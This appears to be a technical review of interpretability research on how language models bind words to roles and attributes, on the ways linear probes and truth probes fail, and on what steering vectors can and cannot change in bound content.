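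Ordering tags explain model behaviour well for two or three pairs, but not for longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of 3 to 20 groups, and found that they combine three mechanisms.

Suppose a text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and then asks what Tim loves.

- The positional mechanism finds that Tim is in the fourth group and retrieves the drink or food from that group.
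- The lexical mechanism looks for the item whose vector contains information about Tim.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself. It matters most for questions such as "Who loves tea?". The vector at "Tim" can't contain "tea", because that word comes later. But the vector at "tea" can contain a pointer to "Tim", which the model then follows.

To distinguish between the three possibilities, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on a second text, in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, with the question of what Ann loves. They copied the activation at this text's last token into the model's run on the first text, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. If the activation contains a position, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the first text. If it contains Ann's name, the answer should be "ale". If it contains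 a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie".

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled Gemma-2-2B's answers only near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of answers, and many others came from groups close to the correct position. There, the model relied more on the lexical mechanism when the answer was the last word of its group, and on the reflexive mechanism when it was the first. Similarly, linear probes could easily identify the first and last groups by position but often confused the middle ones, and this confusion increased as the list grew.

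To test whether the reflexive mechanism is a pointer rather than a copied answer, the researchers changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the first. Copying the activation at the same layer no longer made the model answer "cod". Copying it one layer later did, because by then the model had retrieved the word itself.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of group $i$:

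$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms select. The first term is a bell curve. Its width $\sigma$ and the lexical and reflexive weights all vary with position in the list. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The similarity between the formula's predictions and the model's probabilities averaged 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A purely positional rule that always chose group $i_P$ scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for assigning equal probability to every group.

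These results limit what the factorizability test shows. When Feng and Steinhardt copied the activations for Italy from a text about Carol, those activations may well have contained Carol's name. The model could still have used the positional tag to answer the question about Alice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models fall back on position when the word that a lexical or reflexive signal refers to is missing from the text. The test therefore shows that a tag is enough to link two pairs, but it doesn't rule out that a country's vector also contains information about its resident.

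The balance also changes with distance. When the researchers inserted up to 10,000 tokens of neutral sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became very imprecise in the first half of the text, except for the first group. They suggest this is one reason language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

Storing pairs across separate tokens avoids one limit of tensor products and vector symbolic architectures, since no single vector has to hold all the pairs. But the model still has to distinguish the tags, and recall falls as pairs are added. Ravulapalli and Chadha's *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) measured how many pairs it takes for recall to drop halfway to chance in open models with up to 3 billion parameters. This number grew roughly as model size to the power of 0.82. Their wider survey, which used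 a coarser measure, found no such growth in the Pythia models, where the number stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The experiments don't identify the cause.

### The comparison inside attention heads

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) looked inside individual attention heads for the comparison of tags. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lists of nine objects in nine boxes, asked where one object was, and selected nine heads that often attended to the correct box.

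Their method multiplies each query vector $q$ with a key vector $k$ in every combination of entries, and compares the averages for matching and non-matching boxes:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

The main directions of this matrix show which parts of the query and key the head compares. To isolate order, the researchers compared the box in the same place as the object with boxes in other places. The comparison of order usually took two or three dimensions, and a separate comparison of object names took nine or ten. Swapping both parts of the keys between the correct box and another box moved most of the attention to the other box. Swapping only the order part or only the name part moved some of it, and swapping the same number of random directions had a negligible effect.

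So these heads compute a low-rank version of $x^\top M y$. In the name comparison, the keys of box tokens clustered by the object in the box, which is also evidence that a box's token contains information about that object. Here, a linear projection can apparently find a partner's name in a single vector. But neither comparison explains the whole attention score, and the method finds only the features that researchers choose to contrast.

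### Tracking what characters believe

A model may also need to link facts in a text to the characters who know them. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. They then asked what one character believes a container holds. The answer may be "unknown" if that character didn't see it being filled.

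Llama-3-70B-Instruct gives each character, object and drink an index for its order of mention. It copies the character's and object's indices to the token for the drink. To answer a question about a character and an object, such as Bob and the bottle, the model uses their indices to look up the drink's index, then uses that index to look up the drink.

Prakash and colleagues call such a lookup a lookback. The model makes two copies of a reference. It places one, the address, next to information it may use later, and the other, the pointer, at the token where it will use that information. Attention then matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the information stored there.

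One experiment shows that a language model can hold a pointer to an answer before it retrieves the answer itself. The original story's answer was "coffee". A second story mentioned the characters and objects in the opposite order and used new drinks, with "tea" as its answer. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the second story into the original. At layers 34 to 52, this made the model answer "beer", the other drink in the original story, because the activation pointed to whichever drink came first. After layer 56, copying the activation made the model answer "tea" in all 80 test cases, because the model had already retrieved the word.

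In another experiment, a link depended on activations at two places in the text. Some stories stated whether one character could see the other. The researchers copied activations from a story in which a character could see the other's actions into one in which they couldn't. Replacing the activations of the sentence about visibility changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, while replacing those of the question and answer tokens changed it only after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when both were replaced. Prakash and colleagues attribute this gap to a mismatch between pointer and address. A researcher who edited only one of these places could wrongly conclude that the model didn't represent visibility at those layers.

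Most of these texts describe situations that don't change. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) identified a small set of attention heads that update the links between entities and attributes when the situation changes. The signature of these links appears in both queries and keys in Gemma models, but mainly in keys in Llama models. A probe that works on one model family may therefore need to be trained on different activations in another.

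### Addition or multiplication?

The table shows what each kind of link leaves in the vector of a pair's later word, such as "tea" in "Tim loves tea".

| Kind of link | What the later word's vector contains | What a probe on that vector could read |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering tag | The word and an index | Which pair it belongs to, but not the partner's name |
| Grid cell | The word, an entity index and a relation index | Which entity and relation, but not their names |
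| Lexical | The word and information about its partner | Possibly the partner's name |
| Reflexive | The word and a pointer to its partner | Possibly the partner's identity |
| Direct binding | Both members of the pair | The complete pair |

Adding tags preserves the pairings here because each word has its own token, and addition loses pairings only when one vector holds two or more of them. The model still multiplies, but it does so later, when an attention head compares two tokens, whereas a tensor product multiplies when it stores the pair.

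The grid is itself a small tensor product. If $u_E$ and $u_R$ are its two axes, the code for entity 2 and relation 3 is $2u_E + 3u_R$. The fillers are the numbers 2 and 3, and the roles are "entity index" and "relation index".

The two accounts could thus describe different places in the same network, with tags at individual words and bound pairs at tokens that collect several of them. The good fits of McCoy and colleagues don't rule out tags at individual words. If we append a constant 1 to every filler and role vector, their tensor product includes $f$ and $r$ as well as all the products $f_i r_j$. A matrix $W$ can map this product to $f + r$, so the sum of a word vector and a tag vector is also a linearly transformed tensor product.

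The accounts do conflict about the vector at a single word. If tags are purely additive, moving a word from the first pair to the second changes its vector in the same way for every word. Let $h(a,k)$ be the average activation for attribute $a$ in pair $k$, over many texts. Then for any two attributes $a$ and $a'$,

$$[h(a,2) - h(a,1)] - [h(a',2) - h(a',1)] = 0$$

If the network instead multiplies by a matrix $M_k$ for each pair, the result is $(M_2 - M_1)(f_a - f_{a'})$, which is generally nonzero.

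The success of average tag differences favours addition but doesn't prove it. Country vectors probably have much in common, and multiplying their shared part by $M_k$ would also produce the same change for every country. The transfer from food to countries is better evidence for addition, because food and country words have less in common. But accuracy fell from 88% to 80% in that transfer, so part of the change may depend on the word.

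A decisive experiment would measure this word-dependent difference for many kinds of words and then remove it from the activations. If the model still links the words correctly, the additive part is enough, but mistakes would mean that the word-dependent part matters too.

A second experiment could locate the link. In the text about Alice and Bob, researchers could swap the tags at the two countries while holding the activations at the full stops fixed. They could then replace only the activations at the full stops with those from a text in which the countries are swapped. If only the first change affects the answer, the model relies on the tags for that question, even if a probe can decode who lives where from the activations at the full stops.

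## Where have linear probes missed or misread structured content?

Linear probes have failed on structured content in three ways. A network may hold the information in a form that no linear probe can read. A probe may learn a different variable that happens to match the intended one in the training data. Or a probe may correctly read information that the network never uses. Only the first failure shows up as low accuracy. In the other two cases the probe does well on its own test set, so researchers find the problem only if they look for it.

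### Order stored as magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to read up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them. The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which use learned gates to control how much of each input enters the state vector. Their state vectors had between 48 and 1,024 entries, and networks of every size repeated 95 to 100% of sequences without error.

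The largest networks stored each position in its own part of the state, where linear probes could read it. The smallest gave a symbol the same direction in every position and marked the position by the size of the vector. In a simple version of this code, each symbol has 0.4 times the strength of the one before it:

$$h = x_1 + 0.4\,x_2 + 0.16\,x_3 + \dots$$

Suppose there are only two symbols, with the codes +1 and −1, and every sequence has two symbols.

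| First symbol | Second symbol | Code |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1.4 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.6 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| +1 | +1 | 1.4 |

A linear probe can read the first symbol, which is the sign of the code. The second symbol alternates as the code increases, so a probe with a single threshold gets at most three of the four cases right. But the second symbol can still be recovered, because subtracting the first from the code leaves 0.4 or −0.4, and the sign of that remainder gives the second. A GRU can do the same while it repeats the sequence, because it receives each symbol it outputs as its next input and can remove that symbol from the state. Csordás and colleagues call these codes onion representations because one layer has to be removed before the next can be read.

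In networks with 64 entries, a linear probe recovered 1% of the sequences, an ordinary nonlinear probe recovered 4%, and a probe designed to remove one symbol at a time recovered 97%. These scores are for entire sequences, so some single positions may still have been readable. But a researcher who tried only the first two probes could easily have concluded that the state contained almost no information about order.

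The networks also used the magnitude code. To replace one symbol in the state, Csordás and colleagues added the difference between the new and old symbols' vectors, scaled for the position. In the 64-entry networks, this produced the intended sequence in 87% of cases. Exchanging a separate linear subspace for each position never worked.

Lack of space is part of the explanation. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 pairs, and each would need its own distinguishable direction in 64 dimensions, while the magnitude code needs only 30 directions. How the network reads the code also matters. When the researchers stopped feeding the outputs back in, 64-dimensional networks learned a code that linear probes could read in 89% of cases.

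Csordás and colleagues present the onion code as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. Whether it is one depends on how the hypothesis is defined. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that a network represents features linearly from the claim that a later step can access them linearly. The onion code fits the first claim because it is a sum with one vector per bound pair. It is also a tensor product, with the numbers 1, 0.4 and 0.16 as its role vectors. But these roles aren't linearly independent, so exact unbinding is impossible and linear access fails.

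### Partial failures in larger recurrent networks

Zhang and McCoy found a milder version of the problem in networks with 256 entries. The networks copied or reversed sequences of six tokens from a vocabulary of 20 without error. The table shows a linear probe's percentage accuracy in identifying the token at each position. LSTMs are another type of gated network.

| Network and task | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
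|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, copying | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 94.3 | 95.0 |
| GRU, reversing | 58.7 | 85.8 | 91.5 | 98.4 | 100 | 100 |
| LSTM, copying | 100 | 97.8 | 91.1 | 86.7 | 85.1 | 96.2 |
| LSTM, reversing | 65.9 | 70.6 | 75.4 | 87.1 | 98.9 | 100 |

Simple recurrent networks without gates had no such problem, with at least 99.8% at every position.

The probes did best on the tokens the network has to output first and mostly worse on later ones. We would expect this pattern if the gated networks kept the next output strongest, as in an onion code, but Zhang and McCoy did not test for that. Linear probes derived from the fitted tensor product formula were mostly weak at the same positions, even though the decoder worked almost perfectly with that formula, as described earlier. A linear probe has to read each position in a single step, while the decoder can process the stronger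 tokens first.

Nobody seems to have demonstrated an onion code in a transformer. Csordás and colleagues think it could arise there, because language models store far more features than the residual stream has dimensions. But a transformer can keep each word's information at that word's token, which reduces the need to fit a whole sequence into one vector.

### Black and white, mine and yours

In the Othello example from the first section, linear probes for "black" and "white" did much worse than probes for "mine" and "yours". The model's encoding was linear, but the researchers' "black" and "white" labels did not match it.

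To see why, let $c$ be +1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one, and let $m$ be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A piece belongs to the player about to move if $c\,m = 1$. Suppose the network stores only this product, along a direction $v$. On black's turns the activation contains $c\,v$, and on white's turns it contains $-c\,v$. Over a whole game the two cancel, so black and white pieces have the same average code and a linear probe finds no difference. (The probes also had to recognize empty squares, which look the same to both players. That probably explains some of their accuracy.)

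*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) cites intervention experiments showing that the network used the linearly readable board state to choose its moves. The same mismatch between a probe's labels and a model's encoding could arise in a dialogue if the model stored "the current speaker" and "the listener" rather than "the user" and "the model".

If researchers had trained the black-and-white probe only on black's turns, it would have looked excellent on those turns but got the colour of every piece wrong on white's turns.

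### How a truth probe reverses

Truth probes have failed in exactly this way. Researchers train them on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and false counterparts, then test them on statements with "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, model the activation at the final full stop as

$$a = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction, and $t_P$ is a direction for the product of truth and polarity.

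The product $\tau p$ is the truth value of the claim with any "not" removed, so $t_P$ indicates whether that claim would be true. For example, "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true ($\tau = 1$) and negated ($p = -1$), so $\tau p = -1$, which matches the fact that "Paris is in Australia" is false. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found three perpendicular directions in Llama-2, one for the truth of the whole statement, one for the truth of the claim without "not", and one for polarity.

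For affirmative statements the two kinds of truth are identical, so the training data can't separate them. Consider a probe that uses the difference between the average true and the average false affirmative statement, which is $2(t_G + t_P)$. For negated statements the same difference is $2(t_G - t_P)$. The probe's average lead for true negated statements over false ones is therefore proportional to

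$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

If $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, the probe still works on negated statements. If the two are equally long, it gives true and false negated statements the same average score. If $t_P$ is longer, it rates false negated statements as more truthful than true ones.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports this whole range within a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper uses AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a complete reversal. From layer 4 on, probes trained on affirmative statements were almost perfect on other affirmative statements, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related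 variance and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers, $t_G$ dominated and the probes transferred well.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes mainly capture polarity, a surface feature, but the reversal suggests that these probes respond to the claim inside the sentence and don't account for the "not" that applies to it. A probe that detected only the word "not" would give all negated statements about the same score, for an AUROC near 0.5. To get nearly all of them backwards, a probe has to distinguish cities paired with the right country from cities paired with the wrong one.

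### Which differences do truth probes survive?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes trained on affirmative statements also work on negated ones, using six topics. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

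This is plausible, but they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which requires little more than a $t_G$ slightly longer than $t_P$. They also used only one layer per model, and other layers might have given a different ranking. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong.

Training on both polarities largely solves the problem with negation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) computes the difference between true and false statements separately for affirmative and negated sentences, then adds the two differences, which cancels $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$. Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions by least squares, and $t_G$ accurately classified affirmative and negated statements on topics left out of the fit. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes that Bao and colleagues trained on both polarities also transferred to sentences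 joined by "and" or "or", usually better to those with "and".

Researchers could fix this because they knew that polarity mattered. Other differences between training and use have also caused failures:

- **Instructions:** Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple facts, this made the probe's direction almost perpendicular to the one without the question. Probes trained without it did much worse at some layers when the question was present.
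- **Counting:** A probe trained on whether exactly two of two listed cities are in a given country had an AUROC of only 0.57 when the list contained five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82.
- **Conversations:** Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found good transfer between short conversations that end on a lie, but poor transfer to longer ones in which the lie comes earlier.

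The counting result is hard to interpret because Poulis and colleagues didn't test whether the model could answer the counting questions. The score of 0.82 may therefore reflect the model's mistakes more than the probe's. In the recurrent networks, we know the information was present because the networks reproduced the sequences.

The conversation result matters more for monitoring because a monitor that reads only the last token needs a direction for "someone lied earlier", which may differ from the direction for "this statement is false". Testing only the latest statement would not show whether the two directions differ.

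### Exclusive-or features

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a 2024 forum post by Samuel Marks, gives the strongest evidence that linear probes can read combinations of features. Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" before statements about cities, half of them negated, and trained probes on LLaMA-2-13B's activation at the full stop. A linear probe could read whether exactly one of the words "Alice" and "not" was present (their XOR), although the model had no obvious reason to compute this. Other arbitrary pairs of features gave the same result.

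The activation must encode the combination of the speaker and "not", because the equal-sums proof shows that a sum of separate vectors for each could not support such a probe.

That extra term also makes misreading more likely. Let $a$ and $b$ be two features with values of +1 or −1, and suppose that the activation contains

$$\alpha\,a\,v_a + \beta\,b\,v_b + \delta\,ab\,v_{ab}$$

with perpendicular directions of length 1. The product $ab$ carries the same information as the XOR. If $b$ is always +1 in training, a probe for $a$ learns $\alpha v_a + \delta v_{ab}$. When $b$ changes to −1, its lead shrinks from $\alpha^2 + \delta^2$ to $\alpha^2 - \delta^2$. Truth and polarity are one example, and any feature that stays constant during training could have the same effect.

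Linear probes often do much better than chance when another feature, such as the speaker, changes between training and testing. They would always fall to chance if the model represented the XOR of the two features as strongly ($\delta$) as the probed feature itself ($\alpha$). In Marks's data, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, although transfer from affirmative to negated statements was poor. The single features also accounted for more of the variation in the activations than their XOR did. If $\delta$ were half of $\alpha$, a probe would keep 60% of its separation between the two classes.

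One commenter on the post suggested that networks represent useless combinations of features because of interference. If an attention head helps to copy two features, $a$ and $b$, it may write less of $a$ when $b$ is present. The vector for $a$ then depends slightly on $b$, which is enough to create a term for $ab$.

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) gives a related explanation based on a small network trained to compute "and" for every pair of inputs. The network's neurons mix many inputs, so a linear readout can also reconstruct other combinations, including XOR. But XOR needs larger weights, about 2.4 times as large overall as those for a single feature in Newgas's worked example. Most training methods for probes penalize large weights, so when either the feature or the XOR would fit the data, a probe will tend to learn the feature.

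The finding may not hold generally. A probe can get 75% on an XOR without detecting it, because answering yes whenever "Alice" or "not" is present is right for three of the four combinations. When one commenter tried to replicate the result with product reviews on another model, probes identified each feature with over 90% accuracy but reached at most 75% on their XOR. Another reported that probes on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model exceeded 75% only at the last layer and at one point in training. When Marks shuffled LLaMA's weights, the probe didn't beat 75% either, so the XOR in the original model is not simply a by-product of its architecture.

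These were all informal tests on older models. They show that XORs of unrelated features can be readable, but not how common this is in current models.

### Information the network does not use

A probe may well be able to decode the XOR of "Alice" and "not" even though the model doesn't use it. High probe accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the XOR, and may even result from memorization by the probe.

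Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect memorization by probes. For a probe that predicts each word's part of speech, the control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

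A role probe may memorize which words usually fill a role. If "doctor" is the agent in 90% of the training sentences that mention doctors, a probe can do well by identifying the word. A control task would show how easily the probe memorizes such associations. Testing the probe on new nouns that each appear equally often in both roles would show more directly whether it detects the role.

Two other controls test whether high probe scores could come from the probe itself or from picking the best layer. Bao and colleagues trained truth probes on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes had not created the truth signal themselves. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* compared its score of 0.938 with an average chance score of 0.588, which is above 0.5 because it allows for picking the best of many layers.

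The split into training and test data can also mislead. Some of Marks's probes scored well below 50%, which looks like a reversed direction. Commenters on the post traced this to a small, balanced dataset. If half of the dataset's statements about India are true, a training set with mostly true ones leaves mostly false ones for the test set. A probe that learns "India means true" will then do worse than chance on those. This artefact could mimic a mild reversal but is unlikely to produce an AUROC near 0.

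None of these controls shows that a network uses the information a probe decodes. To show this, researchers have to change the activation and observe the output. Wattenberg and Viégas cite several studies in which the best direction for predicting a model's behaviour was not the best one for changing it.

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) offer a possible reason why earlier researchers had little success editing a maze's connections along the directions of linear probes. Their models read a maze as a list of connections between cells, separated by semicolons, and then output the path. One model represented each connection with two features, a general one for semicolons and a specific one for the connection. They suggest that a probe's direction mixes the two, so editing along it also disturbs the semicolon feature. A second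 model used a single direction for each connection. Both models solved over 94% of mazes, so which one had a single direction to edit could not be told from their performance.

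## What does adding a steering vector do to bound content?

A steering vector is the same for every text. If we add $\alpha v$ to an activation $h$, a linear readout with weights $w$ changes by

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) - w \cdot h = \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $h$, so a vector that raises the score of "dog as subject" raises it by the same amount whether the current subject is a cat, a postman or already a dog. This constant increase may be enough to make a model generate text about dogs. But an edit that changes who chases whom usually has to depend on the current subject and object.

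### Replacing one filler

In a tensor product code, turning the subject from a cat into a dog means adding

$$(f_{dog} - f_{cat}) \otimes r_{subject}$$

Adding $f_{dog} - f_{cat}$ to the subject role changes "cat chases postman" into "dog chases postman", and it works with any other verb or object. But if the subject is a wolf, the subject role ends up with $f_{wolf} + f_{dog} - f_{cat}$, so wolf and dog score equally. No single vector can exactly replace the subject with dog in every sentence, because it would have to subtract a different filler for each original subject.

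There are two ways around this. We can skip the subtraction and add $f_{dog} \otimes r_{subject}$ with a strength above 1. Dog then outscores the old subject, but the old subject is still in the code, where a later layer could pick it up. Alternatively, we can read the current subject and remove it:

$$h' = h - (h\,u_{subject}) \otimes r_{subject} + f_{dog} \otimes r_{subject}$$

Here $u_{subject}$ is the unbinding vector, so $h\,u_{subject}$ is the filler in the subject role. This edit works for every subject, but it isn't a steering vector, because the part it subtracts depends on $h$.

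### A "dog" vector without a role

Researchers usually make steering vectors for concepts, not for concepts in particular roles. Suppose they average over texts in which dogs are subjects half the time and objects half the time. The result binds "dog" to the average of the two roles:

$$v_{dog} = f_{dog} \otimes \tfrac{1}{2}(r_{subject} + r_{object})$$

Adding this with strength $\alpha$ to the toy code for "cat chases dog" gives

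$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\ \alpha/2&1+\alpha/2\end{pmatrix}$$

In the subject column, cat scores 1 and dog scores $\alpha/2$. The subject is therefore still cat when the strength $\alpha$ is below 2, and the code decodes as "dog chases dog" when it is above 2. No positive strength produces "dog chases cat", because the vector also strengthens dog in the object role.

At a strength of 2, the added vector is as long as the code for the whole sentence. More generally, for $k$ perpendicular roles with one filler each, the threshold is $k$, and at that strength both the added vector and the sentence code have length $\sqrt{k}$. Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that strong steering can degrade a model's text. Overwriting every role at once might be one reason.

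The threshold depends on the comparison texts. If they contain cats wherever the other texts contain dogs, the steering vector also subtracts "cat" from both roles, and the threshold falls to 1, but the result is still "dog chases dog".

### Swapping two fillers

To turn "cat chases dog" into "dog chases cat", we have to add

$$(f_{dog} - f_{cat}) \otimes (r_{subject} - r_{object}) = \begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

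To go back, we add the negative of this matrix. If the training data contain equally many examples of each change, the changes cancel and their average is zero, even though the two sentences have different codes. With plain sums of word vectors, the steering vector for word order was zero because both sentences had the same code.

No single steering vector can turn each of two different codes into the other, whether or not the codes are tensor products. If adding $v$ changed $h_1$ into $h_2$ and also $h_2$ into $h_1$, then $v$ would equal both $h_2 - h_1$ and $h_1 - h_2$, which is possible only if the two codes are identical.

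With unbalanced data, the average isn't zero, but the vector still doesn't swap anything. If every example goes from "cat chases dog" to "dog chases cat", the vector makes the dog the subject and the cat the object. A sentence that already has this order keeps it. In "the driver pays the passenger", the same vector adds some "dog" to the driver's role and some "cat" to the passenger's.

A fixed matrix can do what a fixed vector can't. Multiplying the code on the right by

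$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

exchanges the two columns, and so swaps subject and object whichever nouns they are. *MetaSteer* (2026) lists learned operators and rotations among the newer alternatives to steering vectors. It argues that a single vector can't suit every context if a concept's representation varies with the input.

### Additive tags are easier to edit

If a model adds a tag to each word at its token, we can move a word from the first pair to the second by adding $b(2) - b(1)$ there. This difference doesn't depend on the word, so the same vector can rebind any word. That is why Feng and Steinhardt could exchange tags using averages over many texts. But to exchange two words, we have to add the vector at one token and subtract it at the other, so we need to know which word has which tag.

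Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, made edits of this kind. They asked models questions such as "Is the blue square to the left or right of the green triangle?", where the first object is the target and the second is the reference. They tested three vision-language models, using either an image or a description of it, and the three language models these are built on, using only the description.

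To get a vector for each location, such as "left", Song and colleagues subtracted each object's average activation from its activations and averaged the results over the objects at that location. They then replaced each object's location vector with the other's at the two objects' names in the question. At the best layer, this reversed the answer in 75 to 94% of cases with images and 54 to 87% with descriptions. In the language models alone, it reversed 46 to 65% of answers. Random vectors of the same length had much less effect. The edit uses fixed vectors, but the researchers had to look up both objects' locations to choose which ones to add.

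They also estimated a role direction by taking each object's activation as target, subtracting its activation as reference, and averaging the differences over objects. For objects outside the training scenes, the differences pointed in nearly the same direction as this average, as we would expect from an additive tag. But the objects were all coloured shapes, so multiplication could also explain this, as with the country tags.

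Song and colleagues then added the role direction at the target and subtracted it at the reference. Adding it at both would cancel out if a later layer compares the two objects. The directions came from simple drawn scenes, but they also helped with photographs. Each question had two versions, with target and reference exchanged, and the share of questions that models answered correctly in both versions rose in all nine settings, by 0.5 to 8.8 percentage points. This edit reinforces the roles that the question already assigns. Reversing the signs weakened the models' preference for the correct answer more than random directions did.

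### When the change depends on the other filler

In a sum of bound pairs, replacing one filler takes the same vector whatever fills the other roles. Shu (2026), in *Shared relations, specific choices*, found that this can fail in three small language models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The texts gave two people one of two colours each, for example "Lina is red and Niko is blue", and then asked about one of them. Shu split the activation at the question into four parts:

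$$h_{ab} = \mu + aA + bB + abI$$

Here $a$ is +1 or −1 depending on Lina's colour, and $b$ depends on Niko's colour in the same way. The vectors $A$ and $B$ are the separate effects of the two colours. $I$ is their interaction, which encodes whether the two colours are the same. In a sum of bound pairs, $I$ is zero.

Changing Lina's colour adds $2(A + I)$ if Niko has one colour and $2(A - I)$ if he has the other. If $I$ is longer than $A$, these two changes point in partly opposite directions. Shu measured these effects in the output of a middle attention layer. The interaction accounted for 49% of the squared length of the three effects in GPT-2 Small, 82% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 65% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Qwen2.5, the cosine between the two changes was about −0.8, so they were nearly opposite. A steering vector averaged over Niko's colours would be $2A$, which leaves out the interaction, the larger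 part of the change.

Most of this interaction probably comes from the model detecting that the same word occurs twice. When Shu used different words for the same category, the interaction fell from 48% to 6% in Qwen2.5 and from 56% to 8% in Llama. The output of one attention layer is also only part of the residual stream, and the rest could contain more of the separate effects. Still, a steering vector made from repeated words could work poorly for reasons that a tensor product wouldn't predict.

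### Replacing coloured shapes in images

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, tested whether they could replace one object in a crowded picture by editing activations. They used six colours and six shapes, which make 36 combinations, and estimated a direction of length 1 for each. To replace a red square (A) with a blue triangle (B), they changed every image token as follows:

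$$h' = h - (h \cdot v_A)\,v_A + (h \cdot v_A)\,v_B$$

The size of the edit is the token's projection onto the direction for "red square", so tokens that show other things change little and the researchers don't have to choose a strength. The edit is a linear transformation of the activation, so unlike adding a constant vector, it takes into account what the activation already contains.

An edit counted as successful only if the model then reported the blue triangle and a third object, C, but not the red square. The three objects shared no colour or shape. The researchers used only pictures that the model described correctly without the edit, both in the original version and in a version where the blue triangle actually replaced the red square.

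They compared several ways to find the directions, including a probe that learns which image tokens to attend to and a simpler probe on the average of all tokens. For class averages, they averaged the activations for each combination over single-object pictures and subtracted the overall mean. They also restricted the probes' directions to ten dimensions, five for colour and five for shape. The table shows the percentage of successful edits.

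| Source of the directions | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, ten dimensions | 44.2 | 46.8 | 17.9 |
| Average-token probe | 53.5 | 2.9 | 10.4 |
| Average-token probe, ten dimensions | 37.8 | 3.0 | 20.8 |
| Class averages | 78.1 | 35.9 | 75.3 |

Averaging can recover the vector for a combination such as "red square" whether or not that vector is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. So Savietto and colleagues' suggestion that Qwen and Gemma bind colour and shape by addition doesn't follow from class averages working best in those models. If a model had an unrelated random vector for each of the 36 combinations, averaging the tokens that show red squares would still recover the vector for "red square", and replacing it with the vector for "blue triangle" would still work. The same is true if a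 model binds colour and shape with a tensor product.

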